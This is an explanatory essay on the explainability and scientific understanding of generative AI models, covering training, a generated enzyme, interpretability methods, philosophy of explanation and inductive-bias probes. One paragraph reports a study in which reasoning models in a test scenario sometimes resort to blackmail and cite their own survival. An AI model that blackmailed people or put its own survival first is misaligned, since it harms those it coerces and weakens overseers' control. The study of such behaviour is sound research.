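# Explainability and scientific understanding of generative AI models, and why they are hard to measure

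## Generative models and three things to understand about them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data of the kind it learned from, such as text, images, protein sequences or mathematical proofs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the best-known type. Generative models now produce predictions, molecular designs and proofs that hold up when people check them, but often nobody, including the model's engineers, can say why the output is right or how the program arrived at it. Explainability is the degree to which someone can state why a model produced an output, in terms that a given audience can use. Engineers want explainability for debugging, and regulators want it for accountability. Scientists also want it because they usually want to know why something happens as well as what will happen. Researchers have no agreed way to measure explainability,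 partly because people who ask to "understand" a model's work can mean different things.

### How training works

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, transforms those lists into a probability for every token that might come next. The network's weights (or parameters) are adjustable numbers that determine what the arithmetic does by setting how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A large model has billions of them.

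Nobody knows good values for the weights in advance. Engineers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, and have the model predict the next word of a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then nudges the weights in the direction that makes the correct word slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. In symbols, if $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for all the weights, training looks for a $\theta$ that keeps

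$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

small over the training data. The sum grows whenever the model gave a low probability to what really came next. Some models learn to fill in hidden gaps instead of continuing a sequence, but the loop is the same. Afterwards developers usually fine-tune the model, which means a further round of training on more specialised material such as instructions or human ratings of its answers.

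The designers of a generative model choose its objective and the layout of its network, and they can read every weight and every activation (the number a component outputs for a given input). But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

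Keller and Eisenmann examine this puzzle using a scheme from David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical substrate it runs on. We seem to have such an account for a language model, which predicts tokens through a well-defined series of matrix multiplications on ordinary chips. Yet language models have abilities that nobody predicted from these facts. The gap seems to be in the account of the procedure. A network with random weights performs the same series of matrix multiplications as a trained one but outputs gibberish, so the series alone can't explain what the trained network does. The difference lies in the values of the weights, which no person chose.

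### A working enzyme as an example

The same method works in biology, because a protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters. *Recent advances in deep learning and language models for studying the microbiome* describes models that build new proteins by predicting each amino acid from the ones before it. ProGen, an early success, learned from 280 million protein sequences. According to *From rules to foundation models*, it produced artificial lysozymes (a family of enzymes) that were about as efficient as natural ones, and some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural lysozymes.

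A more recent paper, *Sequence-based generative AI design of versatile tryptophan synthases* (Lambert, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026), is useful because it tests the generated enzymes so thoroughly. It uses GenSLM, a model that reads DNA in codons, the three-letter units that each specify an amino acid. The smallest version of GenSLM has 25 million weights and had already trained on about 110 million microbial genes. The team fine-tuned it on 30,000 versions of the gene for TrpB, an enzyme that in nature joins two small molecules, indole and serine, into the amino acid tryptophan. From the sequences the model generated, they discarded those of the wrong length, those that software did not predict would fold well, and those more than 90% identical to a known natural TrpB. They had bacteria make 105 of the remaining enzymes, and eleven were clearly active at room temperature.

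One of the eleven enzymes, numbered 230, made more tryptophan in crude cell extract than an earlier lab-evolved enzyme that industry now uses, though it did less well after purification. It also worked with all seven substitute ingredients the team tried, including naphthol, which no natural version of the enzyme is known to process. Its closest natural relative showed activity with only two of the seven. The two proteins differ at 78 of 400 positions, but their predicted folds are nearly identical, and their active sites, where the chemistry happens, differ by a single small chemical group. Lambert and colleagues call the reasons for the versatility "subtle and difficult to pinpoint".

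### Three objects of understanding

Someone who asks "Why is 230 so versatile?" may want to understand the output, the model's computation or the phenomenon in the world. If they mean the output, they want to know which of the protein's 78 differences matter and what they do. If they mean the computation, they want to know what in GenSLM's 25 million weights led to these codons and not others. If they mean the phenomenon, they want to know how enzymes of this family in general catalyse the reaction and what limits the molecules they accept. Lambert and colleagues give reasonable answers to the first two questions without separating them. Their discussion begins with mutations in the protein's loops and soon turns to the training data and the fine-tuning strategy.

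The phenomenon is the easiest of the three to separate from the others. Before GenSLM existed, biochemists had studied for decades how tryptophan synthase works, and they knew TrpB's catalytic cycle, down to the lysine that holds its helper molecule in place. But they could not tell from this that a sequence like 230 would be so permissive, let alone how a model would reach it.

A team could also understand the output without examining the model's internals. They could reverse the 78 changes singly and in groups, measure each variant, and determine the enzyme's structure in the laboratory. Chemists already study machine-designed enzymes in similar ways. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* reports high-resolution structures of six designs, which showed active sites placed almost atom for atom as intended. Explaining 230 would draw on general chemistry, so understanding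 this enzyme is not entirely separate from understanding enzymes more broadly. But the explanation could easily apply only to this protein. The team might find that a handful of changes loosen one of its loops and still not know what governs the rest of the family.

Suppose instead that someone had a perfect trace of how GenSLM generated the amino acid at position 236, the one place where the active sites differ. The trace might show that this amino acid tends to occur with another one further along the chain in the training sequences. That would fully explain a step of the computation, but not what the amino acid at 236 does to a molecule of indole. GenSLM was trained on sequences, without any measurements of what the enzymes can do. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between patterns in data and patterns in the world,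 and treats what it means to understand a model and what it means to obtain understanding from it as separate questions.

The computation is still relevant to the science. Natural sequences survive because they work, so regularities among them partly reflect chemistry. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that when a model outperforms human-designed tools in some field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. That may be true, but inferring a fact about the world from that representation takes a further argument and usually an experiment.

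### Choosing what to explain

Much of the older work on explanation dealt with classifiers, models that put an input into one of a few categories. A lender's model, for example, approves or rejects a loan application. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) quotes a typical explanation: had the loan been 16,000 dollars smaller, the applicant would have received it. This is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that flips the decision. It makes sense because there is a single decision to flip and the same application always gets the same answer.

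A language model gives neither guarantee. For a prompt $x$ it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and then normally draws one answer at random, token by token. Goethals and colleagues list four obstacles. The output is a whole document, with no single dimension along which it could flip. The order of the words in the prompt matters, whereas most counterfactual methods treat the input as an unordered set of features. It is unclear what should stand in for a phrase that one takes out. And running the same prompt again may produce the "changed" output with no change to the input at all.

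They work around this by picking a characteristic, such as toxicity, and attaching a classifier $C$ that detects it. They then mask part of the prompt, changing $x$ to $x'$, and measure how far the probability moves from $P(C(y)=1 \mid x)$ to $P(C(y)=1 \mid x')$. This works, but only for characteristics that somebody has thought to name and that a classifier can recognise.

Researchers generally have to decide what to explain before they can explain it. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) distinguishes explaining one attribute of an output from explaining all of them, and explaining a single exchange from explaining an entire interaction. A single token is probably the best-defined target, because once the preceding text is fixed, the model's arithmetic is deterministic and produces one set of probabilities. A whole answer is more complicated, because each token drawn becomes input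 for the next, so a chance early choice can affect everything after it.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single answer can mislead. The researchers studied models that write out their reasoning before acting, in a test scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some sentences in the reasoning said that the model's own survival came first, and a reader of one transcript would naturally take these for the motive. The researchers took 20 such transcripts from each of four models and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence onward. When the new reasoning didn't mention survival, the distribution of outcomes barely changed, while sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. This undercuts the obvious reading of the single transcript, but only tests the effect of written sentences. Something inside the network could still push towards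 self-preservation without ever appearing in the text.

Language models usually choose each token by a random draw. If a program seeds its random numbers from the clock, a strictly literal explanation of an answer has to include the time at which the program ran. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) uses this example to argue for treating the draw as truly random, which seems right for most purposes. Explanation then stops at the probabilities, so if two tokens were equally likely, there is no further reason why the model produced one rather than the other.

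For the enzyme, this suggests that the question "why exactly this sequence?" may have a disappointing answer, part chance and part the filters and laboratory tests that selected 230. The question of why GenSLM's enzymes tend to accept more ingredients than natural ones is more promising. Lambert and colleagues note that when biologists statistically reconstruct the ancestors of modern enzymes, the reconstructions often show the same breadth. One possibility they raise is that both methods produce something like a consensus of many natural sequences. That would explain the tendency but do little to explain 230's own 78 differences.

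### Two words and the main methods

Researchers disagree about what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that some authors separate the two terms and others use them interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 specialists about the distinction. Seven treated the words as synonyms, ten tied explainability to a model's output, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. The American standards institute NIST nearly reverses these meanings in *AI RMF 1.0*, where explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and interpretability concerns what its output means for the system's purpose. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates NIST's usage with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation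 is that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. He also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to be useful or to obey what people know of the domain, and an explainable model as one that comes with a second model, built afterwards to explain it.

Few researchers stop to sort this out. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from leading machine-learning conferences and found formal definitions of the goal in only 11%. (A language model did the reading, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample, so the figure is approximate.)

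As before, explainability means how well someone can state why a model produced an output, in terms a given audience can use. An interpretability method is any procedure that produces claims about how a model computes its outputs, even if those claims are false or help no one. Mechanistic interpretability is the narrower attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the causal steps of its internal computation.

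Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Some hide or alter a part and record what changes, while others estimate the effect from the slope of the output with respect to each input. For GenSLM, they would score each codon in the context.

Probing tests whether a model's activations carry information about some concept. For example, a researcher could label gene sequences by whether they come from heat-loving organisms, then train a small classifier to predict the label from GenSLM's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

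Ablation and patching change a model's components while it runs. In ablation, researchers switch a component off and see how the output changes. In patching, they replace its activation with one recorded on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" with activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched component helped determine which country's capital the model named.

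Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders address. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers usually find the relevant parts by repeated patching and then work out what each one does. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the methods as a sequence, with probing used to test whether a property is present, patching to test whether a component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis to find the algorithm that connects input to behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026),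 researchers do not yet know whether circuit analysis can scale from narrow tasks to the largest models.

Finally, one can read the explanation a language model writes, either on request or as a chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before its answer. This kind of explanation is by far the easiest to follow. Sharkey and colleagues only partly count reading it as an interpretability technique, because it makes no direct use of the model's internals and the explanation does not always match the process that produced the answer.

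## What scientific understanding is and how it differs from accurate prediction

Nobody can say exactly why Enzyme 230 works, but it is a messy example because chemists already know a good deal about enzymes in general. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine a cleaner one, an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein, but never gives a reason. They expect that the oracle would transform science and technology, and that scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions.

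As with GenSLM, though, knowing how the machine works does not necessarily explain the chemistry. Scientists would presumably most miss understanding the reactions and the proteins themselves, and philosophers disagree about what such understanding consists of.

### Explanations, causes and unification

Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s shaped later debates about explanation, held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and the conditions at the time. To explain why a metal bar rusted, one cites the moisture in the air, the bar's composition and a law connecting them with rust. An oracle that only makes accurate predictions supplies the conclusion without these premises, and for Hempel nothing else of scientific importance is missing. He treated understanding as a psychological by-product because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*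 (2021), a bad explanation can satisfy people, as conspiracy theories do, and a good one can fail to satisfy them.

Michael Friedman objected that knowledge has a psychological side too, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. A follower of Hempel can reply that scientists who have the explanation already have everything worth calling understanding. But Hempel's derivations are not always explanations. One can correctly derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, even though the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall.

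Wesley Salmon thought explanations also needed causation, so that explaining an event means tracing the continuous physical processes and collisions that led to it. This deals with the shadow example, but it includes too much. A cue stick passes both momentum and chalk to a billiard ball, and Salmon's account doesn't identify the momentum as the part that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the same problem with gases. Nobody can follow 6 × 10²³ molecules through all their collisions, and a record of every path would still leave out the important fact that a huge number of other paths would have produced the same pressure. Salmon eventually conceded the point and added that a cause must also make a statistical difference to the outcome. That may not be enough, because different causal arrangements can produce the same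 statistics. A complete record of a neural network's arithmetic probably has the same defect as the record of the molecules, in that it contains every step but does not show which steps make a difference.

Philip Kitcher argued that understanding comes from unification. On his account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, which reduces the number of facts that people must simply accept. Each of the oracle's predictions instead adds a fact to accept. Kitcher's account can also explain why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. We explain the dimensions of poles, mountains and stars by how they formed and what has happened to them since. Deriving dimensions from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it couldn't replace this pattern of explanation because many objects cast no useful shadow.

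Newton's mechanics is a problem for Kitcher's account, however. An astronomer can use it to calculate next year's planetary positions from this year's, or the reverse. Both patterns unify equally well, but we don't think the future positions explain the present ones. One possible reply is that there is no difference between the two directions in fundamental physics. Kitcher did not give this reply, because he wanted to recover our ordinary judgments about cause and effect from unification alone.

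Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, leaves open what kind of explanation science needs and asks what a person must do with an explanation to understand a phenomenon. On his "simple view", someone understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. The oracle's users therefore don't understand, because they have no explanation to grasp. Peter Lipton had already offered a counterexample to views of this kind. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, yet be unable to put it into words. Lipton concluded that this person understands without having an explanation. Strevens replies that people can grasp explanations they cannot state. That seems right, but it makes the view depend heavily on what "grasping" is, and Strevens says he has no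 account of that.

### Understanding as an ability

Other philosophers start from what a person who understands can do. James Woodward's account of explanation centres on what-if questions about how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) similarly describes understanding as an ability that consists of knowing what depends on what and that people demonstrate by making correct inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and foresee what will happen if she changes a part.

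The oracle is a problem for this view because it predicts every experiment, and so answers every what-if question that anyone could test. Its owner can apparently answer them all too. A defender of the view has to insist that the ability belong to the person. The owner has to ask for each answer and can't foresee one from another, whereas the mechanic has something like a map in her head and can work out how a change in one place affects the rest. This is a good reply, but the line between a person's own abilities and their tools is not fixed. Scientists have always relied on notebooks and instruments. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied heavily on computer simulations as not doing "real" theory. Astronomers now accept simulations as a legitimate part of what they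 know.

The most developed account of this kind comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, wanted a criterion that fits how scientists really work and that can accommodate both causal and unifying explanations. It has two parts, and de Regt gave them their current form in a 2017 book. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, set out both:

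- Criterion for Understanding Phenomena (CUP): scientists understand a phenomenon $P$ if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory $T$ and meets the basic epistemic values of empirical adequacy and internal consistency.
- Criterion for Intelligible Theories (CIT): a theory $T$, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a context $C$ if they can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of $T$ without exact calculation.

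Empirical adequacy means, roughly, that the explanation fits what people observe. CUP gives a necessary and sufficient condition for understanding. CIT gives only a sufficient condition for intelligibility, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in some other way.

### The criteria applied to a gas

The kinetic theory of gases shows how the criteria work. It treats a gas as a large number of tiny particles in constant motion. Suppose that $N$ of them, each with mass $m$, fly around a cubic box of side $L$. A particle that moves towards one wall at speed $v_x$ bounces back at the same speed and so delivers a momentum of $2mv_x$. It returns to that wall after a time $2L/v_x$, which makes its average force on the wall $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up the particles and dividing by the wall's area, $L^2$, gives the pressure. No direction is special, so $v_x^2$ is on average a third of the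 full squared speed $v^2$, and

$$p = \frac{N m \langle v^2 \rangle}{3V},$$

where $V$ is the volume and the angle brackets mean an average. Temperature $T$ measures the particles' average kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}m\langle v^2\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$, with $k$ a constant of nature. Substituting this gives the ideal gas law, $pV = NkT$.

A physicist who understands gases can see what will happen without any of this. If she squeezes the gas into half the space, the particles hit the walls more often, so the pressure goes up. If she heats it, they hit the walls harder and more often. If the gas pushes a piston outwards, the particles bounce off a wall that is moving away and come back slower, so the gas cools. By CIT, the theory is intelligible to her because she can see these consequences. By CUP, she and her colleagues then understand why compression raises the pressure, because their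 explanation rests on that theory, fits the measurements and does not contradict itself. A student who has memorised the derivation but doesn't know what the piston does to the temperature has not shown this ability, and neither has someone who asks the oracle and hears "two atmospheres".

The kinetic theory did not fit every measurement at first. It implies that the ratio of a gas's two heat capacities, one at constant pressure and one at constant volume, is $1 + 2/f$, where $f$ is the number of independent ways a molecule can move and store energy. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell expected at least six ways for a molecule that can rotate freely, which gives a ratio of at most 1.33. The measured value for air was about 1.4. Ludwig Boltzmann got 1.4 by picturing the molecules as rigid dumbbells with five ways to move, but he could not say why they should be so rigid. Quantum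 theory later explained why. Physicists kept using the kinetic theory in the meantime, and it would be odd to say they understood nothing about gases. This may be why de Regt calls empirical adequacy a value that scientists can weigh differently from case to case, rather than a strict requirement.

A reviewer of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this flexibility could let a just-so story, invented to fit the facts it is supposed to explain, meet both criteria. De Regt excludes intelligent design on the grounds that nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the evidence. But he accepts psychology and sociology, whose principles he calls loosely circumscribed, and the reviewer doubts that they do much better by this standard. The physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard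 to vary might help exclude just-so stories. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) gives Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that explains the seasons by a marriage contract involving the goddess Demeter's daughter. One could swap in another god or another contract and the story would work just as well, but it is harder to replace the particles' momentum in the kinetic theory.

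### Being told, feeling sure and having it in writing

Adding a reason to each of the oracle's predictions might not give us understanding. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. This person knows the explanation and knows that it is correct, but does not understand why the planets move as they do. Similarly, in Bradford Skow's example, you can know that the litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid without knowing why acid turns it red.

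Some philosophers conclude that understanding, unlike knowledge, cannot pass from one person to another by testimony. This is what one would expect if understanding is a skill, since people don't learn skills such as swimming just by being told about them. But testimony sometimes does convey understanding. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once, probably because you already know about roads and rush hours. Similarly, a one-line reason from the oracle might be all that a specialist needs and be useless to everyone else.

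Understanding also differs from the feeling of understanding. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding, the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle forward, when they are badly mistaken. Such mistakes matter because scientists and laypeople alike use the feeling as a cue that an explanation is correct, as Trout (2002) observes in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*.

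Having a written explanation is also different from understanding. A textbook that nobody reads can contain correct explanations of thousands of phenomena without anyone understanding them. Hempel's account allows for this because it judges explanations by their logic and truth, regardless of whether anyone understands them. On the other accounts, the text is at most a means to understanding, and someone must still be able to use it.

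### Does understanding need truth?

The theory used to derive the gas law treats particles as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. Real molecules take up space and attract each other, so the theory is false, but it still seems to help people understand gases.

Catherine Elgin holds that understanding does not require literal truth. As Páez (2019) notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, she calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and compares them to a paint sample from a hardware store, which can acquaint you with a shade even if the match is slightly off. An obvious objection is that if falsehood is no obstacle to understanding, it is hard to say why the chemists who thought burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston did not understand fire. A more moderate view is that only the central claims have to be true.

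Strevens tries to keep truth by reinterpreting the idealisation. When a physicist sets the long-range attraction between molecules to zero, what she really asserts, on his reading, is that the attraction makes no difference to the behaviour she is explaining. That can be perfectly true. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed a corrected gas law that shows when it is:

$$\left(p + \frac{aN^2}{V^2}\right)(V - Nb) = NkT.$$

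Here $a$ is the strength of the attraction between molecules and $b$ is the space each molecule takes up. In a thin gas, $N/V is small, so both corrections almost vanish and the equation reduces to approximately the ideal gas law. The corrections matter much more when the gas is close to condensing. The ideal gas model cannot explain condensation because it leaves out the attraction between molecules, without which no liquid would form.

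Elgin and Strevens disagree less about the ideal gas model than they seem to. Both can say that it helps you understand why pressure rises in a thin gas, and that it would mislead you about steam turning to water. Unlike the phlogiston theorist, the physicist knows where her falsehood is harmless. Páez extends Elgin's point to machine learning, where he thinks a simplified model of an opaque system can give people understanding even though it does not match the system exactly. That is plausible, as long as someone can also work out where the simplified model is misleading.

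### Four hard cases

Imagine the oracle as a printed table with a row for every possible experiment. Nobody could print it, because proteins of 100 amino acids alone have $20^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{130}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But imagining it helps to compare the accounts of understanding. The table contains no laws, traces no causes and unifies nothing, so it gives no understanding according to Hempel or his critics. It is less clear whether it gives understanding on the what-if account, because it contains the answer to every what-if question. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) draws on work that defines understanding as having a compact representation from which one can recover the facts, rather than a long list of them. But compactness isn't enough, because software could use any regularities in the table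 to compress it into a much smaller file that would look like noise to a person. The representation also has to be one that people can reason with, which is a requirement similar to CIT.

Kepler's laws are compact in a usable way. They hold that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's orbital period $\tau$ is proportional to the cube of its average distance $a$ from the Sun. Habaraduwa contrasts them with the work of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who in 1801 used 22 observations and an equation with six adjustable numbers to predict where the lost asteroid Ceres would reappear. On Habaraduwa's reading, Gauss only predicted, while Kepler explained. But the equation that Gauss fitted came from Kepler's laws, and those laws describe how planets move without giving a reason. Newton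 gave one when he derived them from gravity. His version of the third law is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}a^3,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the mass of the Sun. Both versions tell you that a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long to go round. Only Newton's tells you what would happen if the Sun were heavier. So Kepler's contemporaries were not in the position of the oracle's users. They could answer some what-if questions and see one pattern in all the planets, but they did not know what the pattern depended on.

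AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, is the closest thing in real science to the oracle. Krenn and colleagues called it an oracle in 2022 and argued that it did not directly provide understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense, though people might later gain some with its help. This is fair if the question is why a given protein folds as it does. Biochemists can foresee some features of a fold, such as water-repelling amino acids tending to end up on the inside, but they could do that before AlphaFold, and a predicted shape does not tell them which forces determined the rest. The prediction can still help people understand other phenomena, such as why a mutation disables an enzyme. They may find that, in the predicted shape, the mutation blocks the pocket where the enzyme's target should sit. That is a normal causal explanation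 with an AlphaFold prediction as one of its premises.

A drug with an unknown mechanism differs from the oracle because doctors know that the drug causes the recovery. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but it was 1971 before John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Before then, a doctor could correctly explain that a patient's temperature fell because she took aspirin. Skow would presumably deny that the doctor understood why it fell, as with the litmus paper. Others find this too strict, because you understand why your eyes are watering if you know that you are chopping onions, even if you don't know the chemistry. The doctor seems to have understood a little, and Vane's discovery added a good deal. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so doctors could now see why aspirin irritates the stomach and could expect other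 drugs that block the same process to do so too.

### Whether prediction is enough

An instrumentalist holds that science's job is to predict what we will observe, and that theories and explanations are tools for doing so. On this view the oracle would complete science, and any feeling that something was still missing would be a matter of human psychology. De Regt argues that science aims at correct explanations, that finding them takes intelligible theories, and that science therefore needs intelligible theories. The same review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects, from a position similar to instrumentalism, that an empiricist can deny the first premise and say that explanations have no scientific value beyond the predictions they help us make.

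Many of the practical arguments for understanding do not refute this position. Krenn and colleagues imagine that someone discovers the best possible material for storing energy. It could revolutionise batteries, but they would not count it as understanding if chemists could not use the principles behind it elsewhere. Habaraduwa points out that general relativity predicted black holes before anyone had observed one, while models that only fit data tend to fail on cases unlike those they learned from. These are good reasons to want understanding in the real world, where no predictor is perfect. But an instrumentalist can accept them all, because in each case understanding is valuable as a way to get more and better predictions. The oracle is stipulated to predict perfectly already, so understanding could not improve its predictions. Even de Regt's own argument is somewhat weaker here, since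 it holds that scientists need intelligible theories in order to use them, and the oracle's owners would not have to use any theory.

The problem of choosing questions is harder for an instrumentalist to dismiss. An oracle that predicts the result of every experiment does not tell anyone which experiments are worth asking about. Without understanding to narrow the search, a chemist who wants a better battery could spend her life asking about one candidate after another. The instrumentalist can answer that another machine could do the searching, and perhaps it could. People would then have useful materials and correct forecasts, and the only remaining objection would be that nobody knew why the materials worked or why the forecasts were correct.

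Whether that complaint matters depends on what science is for. Jaegwon Kim held that we look for explanations because we want to understand things. Duncan Pritchard similarly argues that someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will normally go on asking until she sees how. An instrumentalist will say this is curiosity and that science doesn't have to satisfy it. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because the two sides expect the same observations. But the instrumentalist's case depends on the oracle being perfect, and it is much weaker for a real model that might be wrong in ways its users cannot foresee.

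### Relative to a person and a context

On De Regt and Dieks's account, a theory is intelligible when its qualities match the skills and background knowledge of the scientists who use it, so the same equations can be intelligible to one group and opaque to another. Standards also change over time. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin judged whether we understand a subject in physics by whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory fails that test, yet physicists use it every day. Christiaan Huygens, Newton's contemporary, found the idea of gravity acting across empty space absurd, but later generations of physicists grew up with it and found it natural. The example at least shows that intelligent people with the same equations can disagree about whether they have an explanation, though one might say that Huygens understood the theory and merely disliked it, since he could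 follow Newton's mathematics.

De Jong and De Haro stress that the standard for understanding may vary between communities while the criterion stays the same. Once we have fixed the people and the context, whether they can recognise a theory's consequences without calculating is a question of fact, not taste, and an exam could test it. Krenn and colleagues chose this account partly because it lets one judge understanding by its results.

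But it does make a universal scale doubtful. If intelligibility is a relation between a theory, a group of people and a context, then a score for the theory alone leaves out two of the three things intelligibility depends on. Different audiences may also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A physicist might foresee more about enzyme 230 from an account of the energies involved than from a comparison with related enzymes, while the reverse might be true for a biologist. A single score per explanation could not match both rankings. Páez raises the same problem for AI. Doctors and parole officers who use opaque models are not expected to become computer scientists, so an explanation that helps one of these users may not help another.

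A description of perfect understanding does not by itself provide a scale for measuring how far people fall short of it. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti propose five necessary conditions for the ideal: sufficient representational accuracy, intelligibility, sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement and fit. Accuracy and truth may not depend much on the audience, but intelligibility does if de Regt is right, and the conditions don't include a way to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. Wei's formal logic of understanding can express that one person understands why something is so better than another person does, and it places each person's understanding on numbered levels. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round might reach a low level, and an astrophysicist a higher one. But every comparison concerns a single fact, and Wei leaves it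 to whoever applies the logic to decide what makes one level more demanding than the next.

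## Whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying law

An astronomer who uses Kepler's laws and one who uses Newton's will forecast the same positions for a single planet, so the forecasts alone do not reveal which laws they used. Neural networks raise the same problem because developers usually test them on held-out data, which are unseen examples of the same kind as the training data. Any rule that works for that kind of example passes. A network that forecasts orbits could compute the star's pull at each moment, fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue the curve, or combine many rough rules that each work for some orbits. Testing it on more orbits of the same kind will not show which method it uses, because the methods differ only in their answers to other questions, such as how strong the pull is or what would happen if a second star passed by.

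### Testing how a model extends new data

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained models new tasks with very little data. Many functions fit any small data set, and a learner's inductive bias is the way it extends the data to new cases when many extensions fit. A physicist who sees a few measurements from an orbit will try to extend them using masses, distances and velocities. If a network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should tend to extend new data in these terms too. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike ordinary probing, which reads a model's activations, it only looks at behaviour:

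1. Postulate a world model, which is a set of possible states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Generate many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state, through a function drawn at random.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained model on each data set, and have every copy predict outputs for the same unseen inputs.
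4. Check whether the copies treat inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently.

Suppose the inputs are lists of moves along a row of five squares, starting from the leftmost. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end on the second square. A small data set might label some squares 1 and the others 0. A copy fine-tuned on it should then give these two lists the same label, even if it has to guess which label is correct. If $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on data set $D$, and $X$ and $X'$ are two random inputs, the test yields two scores:

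$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(X)=\hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X)=\phi(X')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(X)=\hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X)\neq\phi(X')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether the model makes similar predictions for inputs with the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB score but fails on D-IB. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Because orbits have continuous states, the researchers instead measured how closely the predictions for two inputs tracked each other, and compared this with the same measurement for a reference learner given the true state.

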